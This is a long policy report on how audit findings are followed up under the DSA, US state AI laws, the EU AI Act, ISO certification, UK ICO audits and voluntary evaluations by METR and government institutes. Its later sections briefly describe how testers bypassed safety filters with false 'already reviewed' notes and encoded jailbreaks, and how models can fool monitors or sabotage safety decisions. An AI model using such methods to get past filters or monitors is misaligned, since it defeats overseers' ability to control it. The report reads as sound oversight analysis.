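Critics reply that auditors are declining to give an opinion where a second opinion would be most useful. Albert cites Daniel Holznagel, who has argued that these disclaimers are legally doubtful. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the question. Investigations and appeals can take years, and a finding could remain unresolved throughout.

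The auditors' argument about the standard is reasonable, because their view of what counts as an adequate risk assessment may soon be out of date if the Commission is about to decide the question. Their argument about evidence is weaker. The Commission's file may be secret, but the platform holds most of the facts and must give its auditor access to data, systems and staff. Under the Delegated Regulation, auditors should also adapt their methods and carry out tests when outside information gives them reasonable doubts about a platform's compliance. An official investigation is a strong reason for doubt, so it should normally lead to more testing.

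Auditors could also report facts without reaching a conclusion on the law. BDO could have said whether X now had an assessment of the risks from its use of data, and whether it had examined the possible harms of its policy on borderline posts. In the Yellow Book's terms, BDO would have reported the condition while the Commission settled the criteria. Readers could then have seen whether X had fixed anything since FTI's audit.

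### When the Commission makes the finding itself

The process is much clearer for the Commission's own findings. On 5 December 2025, it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency obligations, including those on its public database of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. Three months earlier, BDO had declined to give an opinion on the provisions covering these two subjects.

X then had to propose a plan to fix the breaches. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reported that the Commission did so although the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had found the plan inadequate overall. The Commission also clarified several points that X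 must take into account, according to *La Comisión acepta el plan de acción de X* by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. X has six months, until January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit an audit of the measures to the Commission.

| | Finding by the platform's auditor | Breach found by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Can the platform refuse to act? | Yes, if it gives reasons | It risks further enforcement |
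| Who judges the planned repair? | Nobody | The Commission, after hearing the Board |
| Who checks the repair? | The next yearly auditor, who may reach no conclusion | An auditor, after the repair, with a report to the Commission |
| Who can see the result? | Everyone, in the published reports | Everyone can see that the Commission accepted the plan |

In the second process, unlike in the yearly audits, a named body receives the proof and can act on it. But the decision came two years after the investigation opened in December 2023, and approval of a plan took another seven months. The Commission couldn't do this for every minor finding, such as a missing translation. It could, however, respond when a platform refuses a recommendation on a serious risk, and say within a fixed time whether it accepts the platform's reasons. X's refusals in 2024 would have been good first cases.

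X must also supply the audit of its own fixes, so the choice of auditor matters again. An auditor that needs the Commission's criteria should have fewer excuses this time, because the Commission has already found X in breach and approved the plan.

### The third round and ChatGPT

Outsiders can't follow up audit findings until the reports are published, and some reports have been delayed. The platforms are now publishing their third round, and some reports were still missing on 1 December 2026, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026) noted that the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX, which the Commission designated in 2024, had also published no audit report by December 2025.

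In its latest report, Pornhub again refused a recommendation to verify the ages of all its visitors, a step EU officials have called for. It argued that such checks would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that reasoning and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The repeated negative conclusion keeps the dispute in public view, which X's second audit did not do, but Pornhub can give the same answer next year unless the Commission steps in.

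The audits also increasingly concern AI. Scott and Jahangir found that generative AI now appears throughout the platforms' risk assessments, whereas a year earlier most had treated it as an emerging threat. X acknowledges that AI makes it cheaper to produce fake intimate images, but mostly describes the risk as coming from images made elsewhere. The Commission is investigating X over nonconsensual sexual images made with its own chatbot, Grok. An auditor who follows the industry's guidance would have a reason to say nothing about that risk.

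On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to come under the Act's strictest rules (Schumacher, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, 2026). The Commission designated it as a search engine after its developer, OpenAI, declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). OpenAI has until about the end of the year to comply, though the law firm Pinsent Masons gives the deadline as January 2027 (*ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*).

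The period covered by the first audit starts then, and the auditor has up to a year to finish its report. Publication can take three more months, so the public might not read the first findings on ChatGPT until spring 2028. The second audit, a year later, would be the first independent check on most of the repairs. By then, OpenAI might have replaced the model that the finding described.

The Commission's rules allow good tests. For services that use large language models, such as chatbots, auditors should first examine the developer's safeguards and choose their tests based on them. These tests can include attempts to get round the safeguards. The auditor also decides how large a fault must be to count.

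That last decision could matter most. If an auditor applied EY's 5% threshold to the leaking filter, a leak rate of 2% would pass and there would be no finding to close. The auditor would have to use the developer's published limit instead, because a threshold that suits letters about appeals is much too loose for a safety filter.

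## What do AI audit laws and certification rules require after a finding?

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must answer its auditor in writing. Illinois has passed the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models, but the law does not require those companies to answer their auditors. To understand what happens to a finding under any such law or certification scheme, a customer needs to know who audits, who receives the findings, whether the developer must respond, who may close a finding, and what penalty the developer faces for doing nothing.

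### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

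From 1 January 2028, each developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with these and related duties. In the filter case, the 2% leak would matter to this auditor only if the filter blocks something as dangerous as weapon instructions and the 0.5% limit is part of the framework. The audit would not cover a filter against insults.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", list any material deviations with the rationale for each, and recommend improvements to the developer's policies and processes. The Act does not define "material", so the auditor has to decide whether four times the limit counts as material. The rationale in the report will presumably come from the developer,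 and nobody has to judge whether it is a good one.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may redact anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. An unrepaired flaw in a weapons filter is a good reason to redact, because publishing it would show people how to get past the filter. But the Act also entitles state officials who ask for the report only to a redacted version, so they may not be able to read the part they need to judge the repair.

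The developer does not have to respond to the findings, so it need not say whether it accepts a recommendation, when it will make a repair or why it refuses to. It also does not have to update an auditor who reports a serious danger. But if an employee who works on safety incidents reports the same danger through the company's internal channel, the Act requires the company to update that employee every month on its investigation and on what it has done. The company must also share the complaint and its response with its officers and directors every quarter.

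Nobody has the job of closing a finding either. The next year's auditor must report whether the developer complies then, but does not have to check each of last year's deviations. A new auditor may also struggle to check them, because the developer can forbid auditors to copy or keep its materials. But the developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use plus five years. Auditors are entitled to everything reasonably necessary for their work, so a diligent new auditor should ask for that report first.

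The first audits may provide little evidence of whether safeguards work in practice. The Illinois duties to follow a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day, so an auditor who began in January 2028 would have only a few weeks of compliance with the Illinois rule to check. California law already requires developers to follow a framework, so the auditor should also have older records to test. The Illinois Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, though it requires publication within 30 days afterwards.

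In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley treats the audits as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is a fair description of the audit itself, but afterward the public again relies on the developer's account of the repair.

### What a finding could cost the developer

The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The grounds include failing to have an audit and failing to comply with one's own framework, but ignoring a recommendation is not a violation. A bad report is therefore only evidence, and the Attorney General must still decide to sue and then win. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. People harmed by a leaked answer could not sue under the Act.

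The filter's developer could still raise its own limit, but it would have to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, and the earlier breach would still count.

One rule in the Act works against false closure by prohibiting large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks. If the filter's developer announced that it had resolved the audit finding while requests spread over several messages still got through, the Attorney General could treat the announcement as a violation. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt, so the outcome would depend on what evidence the developer had. A clean retest by outsiders would give it a strong defence, but it would have none if it had seen a failed retest. A release record alone would be weaker evidence than a clean retest, and a court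 would have to decide whether it was enough.

State officials might be able to build a register of findings without a new law. From January 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the emergency management agency, containing "all the information required by the Agency". The agency could try to require a list of open audit findings with a planned date for each. Developers would probably object that the Act lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts as the statement's contents.

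Federal rules could eventually replace the Illinois audit requirement. The agency must designate federal laws or guidance that meet certain conditions, and a developer that follows one of them counts as complying with the state Act. One condition is that the federal rules require independent audits "substantially equivalent" to those in Illinois. Since Illinois requires no follow-up, a federal audit law without a follow-up requirement could meet this condition.

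### New York and California require no audit

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require audits (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The bill as introduced would have made large developers hire outside auditors, but legislators dropped the requirement (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). California's SB 53, whose main provision is the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, does not require audits either, although the state's AI policy working group had recommended third-party audits.

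Both laws require developers to publish a framework much like the one in Illinois. The framework must cover how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the report on each new model must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. An outside evaluator may therefore find a fault, but only if the developer has chosen to allow an assessment.

| | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act | California SB 53 |
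|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Every year from 2028 | None | None |
| Who receives audit findings | The developer; then the public and two state offices, with redactions | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Written response to a finding | Not required | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Who declares the matter closed | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
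| Highest penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation |

An incident report resembles a finding that the developer makes against itself, and it requires just as little follow-up. The developer gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. It may amend the report later but need not explain what it has changed to prevent a repeat. In New York, the state office in charge may consider further reporting requirements, including information from after an incident, so it could ask for a corrective action and proof that the action worked.

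An Illinois audit may also lead to penalties in New York and California. All three states penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the state laws becoming a de facto national standard for transparency. A company is likely to publish a single framework for all three. If an Illinois auditor reports that the developer broke it, the attorneys general of New York and California can read the report on the developer's website and consider their own cases. The developer could then face three lawsuits over the same violation, so the finding could cost it more than the Illinois penalty alone.

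### A bias audit with no pass mark

New York City has had an AI audit law for longer than any of these states. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may not use certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

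The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. Suppose it selects 40% of the men and 20% of the women. The women's impact ratio, which is their selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, is 0.5. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 does not set a minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has done what the law requires and may keep using the tool. The penalties are for a missing audit, summary or notice, and are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

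In the Yellow Book's terms, the auditor reports a condition without a criterion, so there is no finding to close. The city left the criterion to ordinary discrimination law, under which a rejected candidate could use the published ratio in a lawsuit. That gives employers some reason to act on a bad result. But the candidate has to learn of the ratio, suspect that the disparity led to the rejection and pay for a lawyer, whereas a city official could have asked the employer what it planned to do.

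### Corrective action under the EU's AI Act

European Union law lets officials order a repair, which the three state laws do not. The EU's AI Act, which is separate from the Digital Services Act, has one set of rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and another for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

A company that supplies a high-risk system and has reason to think the system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. An auditor's report could supply that reason, so the company should not wait for a regulator to confirm the finding. If a national authority finds the breach, it sets a repair deadline of at most 15 working days. A company that misses the deadline faces a ban, a restriction or a recall.

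The main weakness of the EU AI Act here is that there may be no outside auditor to make a finding, because companies assess their own systems before selling them for most high-risk uses, including recruitment. Where the Act requires an outside certifier, the certifier must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer complies, unless the company corrects it by a deadline the certifier sets. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay them until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

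The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

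The AI Act also provides for something close to closure. Before requiring any measures, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This is a formal decision by a public authority to end the matter, which nobody makes under the state laws. But the Commission can make it as soon as the developer has offered the commitments, possibly before any repair has started. An American inspector general would call that finding resolved but keep it open. The Commission could avoid this problem by including an independent test among the commitments, much as X must submit an audit of its repairs under the Digital Services Act.

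### How certifiers grade a fault

A developer can pay for a certification audit even if no law requires one. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routine checks an organisation uses to control its AI. A private certification firm audits the organisation and decides whether to certify it, and accreditation bodies check the certification firms.

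Certifiers of all kinds of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, in which a finding is called a nonconformity. A major nonconformity affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, a definition the EU's railway agency reproduces in *Major nonconformity*. One example of a major nonconformity is significant doubt that effective process control is in place. Several minor nonconformities on the same requirement can also add up to a major one, because together they may show that the system is failing. Certifiers such as Schellman also note "opportunities for improvement", which the client is free to ignore.

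The filter's 2% leak would probably not be a nonconformity, since the certificate covers the management system and not the model's answers, but its cause could be. If the developer ships new versions of the filter without testing them, contrary to its own procedure, a certifier should doubt that the process is under control and grade the fault as major. If it skipped the test once in 17 releases, the fault is probably minor. If the auditor finds four skipped tests, the grade is a matter of judgement, and it matters a lot to the developer.

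### What a certifier must verify

Before issuing a certificate, certifiers must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity and dealt with its cause. For a minor one, they need only accept the client's plan to do so. An organisation can therefore receive a certificate before it has fixed its minor faults.

In a question to European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, someone objected that a certifier had certified a client whose nonconformity "had not yet been demonstrably closed". The questioner argued that under the 2011 edition of the rulebook, failing to meet a requirement of the standard would have counted as a major nonconformity, and the certifier would have had to verify the fix before issuing the certificate. The objection is reasonable from the viewpoint of a customer who takes a certificate to mean that everything is in order. But if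 certifiers withheld certificates over faults as small as a missing signature, clients would have little reason to admit them.

The initial audit has two stages, and the second examines whether the system works in practice. If the certifier cannot verify the repair of a major nonconformity within six months of the last day of the second stage, it must repeat that stage before recommending certification, according to European Accreditation's *Question 36.14 Corrections and corrective actions* (2018). The limit accounts for the ageing of audit evidence, but a developer that releases a version every three weeks would have released about eight more by then.

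To keep the certificate, the client must pass a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, except in years when it renews the certificate. The first must come within 12 months of the certification decision, according to training material from the accreditation body IAS (2021). The certifier usually checks at this audit whether the client carried out its plans to fix minor nonconformities. A client that does not fix a major nonconformity risks losing its certificate.

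When a client changes certifiers, IAS also requires the new firm to take account of the earlier audits and obtain sufficient evidence about past nonconformities, such as reports and documents on the corrective actions. The Digital Services Act placed no such duty on X's second auditor. Illinois could adopt the certifiers' rule with one sentence of legal text.

Certifiers differ in what they accept as proof. Brand Compliance, a certifier in the Netherlands, distinguishes the correction, which fixes the problem, from the corrective action, which removes its cause. It considers a nonconformity ready to close if it no longer occurs under the same circumstances. If it recurs, the client may have misidentified the cause. This test suits a missing approval form, since the auditor can check the next ten forms, but it is too easy for a language model to pass, because resending the six successful requests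 would count as the same circumstances.

A customer normally sees a developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but not the list of nonconformities the certifier found. Before relying on the certificate, the customer should ask the developer which nonconformities are still open, how the certifier graded them and when the repairs are due.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for firms that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of them in the checklist it uses to assess certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

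Under these requirements, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, carry out their internal audits, or recommend specific solutions. For example, it can point out that a developer ships untested filters, but it cannot tell the developer which test to run. GAO, by contrast, expects its auditors to recommend remedies. The certifier never has to judge a repair that it designed, but its clients get less help and must go to someone else if they want to buy advice.

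The requirements also cover the competence of the people who judge findings. The audit team as a group must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. The people who review audit reports, make certification decisions and handle appeals must also know about AI. If the filter's developer appealed by arguing that a test was unrealistic, someone who understands that argument should hear the appeal.

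Certifiers must also have insurance or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to their clients' turnover, to cover injury, damage and financial loss. A firm that certifies a very large developer will need a lot of cover, and its insurer may take an interest in how carefully it closes nonconformities. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

### The UK regulator's 296 recommendations

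Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited companies that make or provide AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. The companies took part voluntarily, and each received its own report. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) gives the combined results and describes how the companies responded, without naming them.

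The auditors made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations and partially accepted the other 3% (about nine). The press release from ICO (2024) says the companies accepted or partially accepted every recommendation, while the report's own summary counts them all as accepted. The difference is small here, but counting partial acceptance as full acceptance hides partial fixes in headline figures.

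Such agreement is unusual. X and Pornhub both refused recommendations from the auditors they had hired. Companies that volunteer for an audit are probably more willing than most to accept criticism. The auditor in this case was also the regulator that could fine them, and agreeing committed them only to a plan.

The ICO followed up only with "certain organisations", those with significant outstanding risks or areas of non-compliance. It reviewed their progress and supporting evidence, and confirmed that they "had undertaken work towards implementing" its recommendations. Checking evidence is better than taking the companies' word for it, and concentrating on the worst risks is a sensible use of a regulator's time. But the ICO did not confirm that the work was finished, and its account of the follow-up includes no count of completed recommendations.

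One of the ICO's examples shows why the missing count matters. A company that collected candidates' profiles from the internet told the public that it kept each profile for a year. In practice, it restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. The ICO recommended that the company review its retention periods and how it applied them. A new policy document would not prove that the company had fixed the problem, because the old policy already promised deletion after a year. The ICO would need to see that the company had deleted old profiles.

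In another case, fixing one fault could have made another harder to detect. Several companies guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, to check their tools for bias. The ICO found that the guesses were too inaccurate for this purpose and that companies often made them without a lawful basis. A company can satisfy the privacy recommendation by no longer guessing, but it then cannot measure bias until it finds another source of data, such as the optional candidate survey that the ICO praised one company for using. An auditor who closes the privacy finding should therefore check what replaced the guesses.

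The ICO returned to the subject in *Recruitment rewired*, for which more than 30 employers volunteered information between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many of them were probably letting software make decisions about candidates without meaningful human involvement, and without all the safeguards the law requires for such decisions. The ICO describes this work as voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation, and its evidence came from employers. A recruiter who bought one of the tools audited in 2024 therefore cannot learn from the report whether the seller finished fixing the problems the audit found. The ICO could ask each seller for the status of the audit recommendations, check a sample, and publish the totals without naming anyone, as it did with the acceptance rates.

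## What happens to findings from voluntary reviews of AI developers?

The companies in the ICO's audits volunteered, but the ICO had the power to fine them. A private evaluator invited in by an AI developer has no such power, and no law requires the developer to reply to its findings. What happens to a finding therefore depends on the contract, the developer's willingness to act, and how freely the evaluator can publish.

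Several of the best-documented cases involve METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers have given it access to their models and free use of them. A developer that dislikes METR's conclusions can still decline to work with it again.

### OpenAI's answers to 17 recommendations

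In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss, so anyone can download them and train them further. A malicious user could train away a model's refusals and teach it more biology, and OpenAI could not recall it. Before the release, OpenAI decided to do this kind of training itself, to see whether the larger model would reach the company's threshold for "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It tried the method on an older model first and asked outside experts to criticise the method. OpenAI later said it wanted its methods reviewed because the training took too many resources for outsiders to repeat.

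METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI had required in advance that each recommendation concern catastrophic risk, improve the testing, and be something OpenAI could do in 14 working days with data it could obtain. METR's role did not include judging whether OpenAI should release the weights.

OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR counted eight as implemented.

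| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

The two counts probably differ because of one urgent recommendation. METR had asked for clear criteria for rating a model "High" and for the reasons behind them. It cared most about ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so the next model's rating might depend on its ProtocolQA score.

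In the model card it published with gpt-oss, OpenAI listed the criteria among the recommendations it had implemented. METR rated the same item as only partly addressed, because OpenAI had described a "holistic process" and published no criteria. When METR raised the point again after the release, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether gpt-oss came close to one or whether OpenAI changed one.

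METR was more generous about another urgent item. It had asked for plots showing how the model's scores rise with more attempts on the biology and cybersecurity tests. OpenAI recorded that it had added both. METR found a plot for only one test in OpenAI's paper but still counted the recommendation as implemented.

OpenAI also published reasons for rejecting three recommendations from its outside reviewers:

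- Reviewers wanted it to let the model try every test several times and keep the best attempt. OpenAI answered that it had done some of this elsewhere and expected little from full reruns.
- They wanted it to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds, because the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI answered that no other test gave the same safety signal.
- They wanted a comparison that allowed for questions OpenAI's closed models refuse to answer. OpenAI answered that those models seldom refused its harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would show little.

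These answers are good in that a specialist could argue with them. But METR counted nine of its recommendations as not fully implemented, and OpenAI gave its reasons for the others only to METR.

A nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to review and approve METR's account, so OpenAI could have kept their disagreement from the public. It did not, and METR reports that its conclusions stayed the same. But OpenAI did have one passage removed because it considers its drafts confidential. The passage compared the published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI followed up on the request for criteria. That restriction would hamper any follow-up, because an auditor can't show readers what changed without citing the earlier version.

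### What government testers found

Government testers attacked safeguards directly in 2025, so they had faults to retest as well as methods to criticise. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to control the user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

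A fault like that is quick to retest, because an unrepaired system would withstand five independent attempts only about 3% of the time. It would take longer to learn whether a new variation on the attack also fails, and a one-day patch is unlikely to have allowed time for that.

UK AISI focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes and to others by training the filters further.

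Anthropic gave its own account in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers got prohibited requests past an early filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed them, and Anthropic patched the flaw. They also built a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks many kinds of prohibited answer, by encoding the conversation in a way the filter missed. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard to address that whole class of attack. The Dutch certifier Brand Compliance would call the patch a correction and the redesign a corrective action.

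The institutes tested successive versions of Anthropic's filters, so they could check the repairs. But the main public accounts of repairs come from the developers themselves. A customer can learn from these accounts that particular weaknesses existed and that the developer acted. For the rest of the dozen or more reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards, a customer can't match each weakness to a repair or a retest.

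### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its first risk report, from 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Because Anthropic's risk reports are arguments, a reviewer mostly finds gaps in the reasoning, which the company can fix by improving the argument, running a new test or lowering its level of confidence.

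METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared alongside a second review by an internal Anthropic team whose job is to look for flaws in the company's safety work. Anthropic replied that its authors largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more discussion could have settled some disagreements, listed possible improvements in an appendix, and published without waiting for consensus. Publishing early was sensible because readers got the report and the objections together. However, "largely agree" falls short of what OMB expects from agencies because it commits Anthropic to no action or date.

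The next round was better documented. Anthropic issued a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and sent METR a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) published a review of each version, with an appendix on how the two reviews differ. Readers can therefore see which objections remained after the revision. X's second audit should have made this possible too, but did not.

METR had good access for this work. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions about specific parts (METR, 2026). METR also assessed the scope of the redactions, whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and how much they mattered. Few auditors review their client's redactions, and the practice is worth copying.

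METR could not confirm in its second review that the public report had been fixed, because Anthropic had not yet updated it. METR expected the update to match the March document in content and promised another review if any change affected its opinion. An inspector general would call this "open and resolved" because the two sides knew what the change would be but Anthropic had not yet published it.

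METR used the same method on the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated research, the prospect of AI doing the work of AI researchers. METR (2026) published one review of the text as it stood in late April and another that took into account the changes Anthropic was expected to make. Some objections remained in the second, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR criticised the use of a survey, because its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

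The argument covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR noted that it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. So even perfect corrections would have closed METR's objections only for models that Anthropic was already moving beyond.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) returned to the question of acceleration. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and there is no procedure for deciding which of them is right. This disagreement is more serious than the one in May, which was only about whether Anthropic's argument had a gap, because it concerns whether the company had reached a threshold it had set itself.

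### When the reviewer agrees for the wrong reasons

METR's review of the chapter on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, shows how a favourable conclusion can hide open findings. The review was published on 20 October, and the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) summarises it in detail in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and it doubted that the company's method would have detected a high risk if there had been one.

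Anthropic had used scores from a test of how well models can hide what they are doing as a stand-in for a model's ability to get past the software that monitors its use inside the company. One of METR's criticisms was that the test leaves out some tricks, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, and that models had since used these tricks in real incidents.

METR recommended that Anthropic attack its own monitoring end to end, as an intruder would, and add to its list of risks a route in which AI corrupts the company's internal decisions about safety. It also named four pieces of redacted information that Anthropic should publish. METR rated some risks higher, and the monitoring weaker, than a reader of the public version would, because it had seen real examples of worrying behaviour in the private version.

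METR's agreement that the risk is low depends on the models' limits, which shrink with every release. The recommendation on monitoring therefore becomes more urgent over time, even if nobody reopens it, yet a developer in a hurry could treat METR's agreement as settling the matter. An auditor who reaches a clean conclusion for a reason that will expire should record that reason and the event that would end it.

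The evidence needed to close these recommendations differs. Anyone can check whether Anthropic has published the four items. To close the monitoring recommendation, METR or another outsider would need to see the results of the attack, and ideally run part of it.

METR did this review under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication or delete any part. Anthropic deleted nothing, and METR reports only small wording changes and improvements to the method of one of its experiments.

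### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic changed those terms in October 2026. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a six-person team from METR access like an employee's, with company equipment, desks and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of its models. Otherwise it encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

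Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic decides what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. In the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can demand that they delete certain categories of information. Only METR is in the top tier for now, with the same publishing rights as the middle tier and much wider access.

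EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it may delete certain categories of material and decides whether a passage falls into one of them. METR can tell readers what access and information it had. Two days before the arrangement was announced, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

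The right to redact had its first big test within three weeks, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

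Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, because a rival would want figures on how a company speeds up its research. But with so much redacted, another auditor who arrives next year can't tell from the public text what METR saw, and so can't check whether it has changed. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence allowed several interpretations, which is a reason to have another evaluator examine it. The simplest remedy would be for Anthropic to keep the full version and show it to any later evaluator with the same clearance, as Illinois requires developers to do for their auditors' reports.

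Publishing findings still has some effect. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that METR's assessment had led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom supervisors station inside the largest banks. METR has comparable access but less authority, because a bank has to act on its examiners' findings. 春夏冬's account of the terms lists who may see, publish and delete things, but mentions no duty for Anthropic to answer a finding. METR can report that a finding remains open, and nobody at Anthropic can stop it, but it can keep that report up to date only as long as Anthropic lets METR stay.

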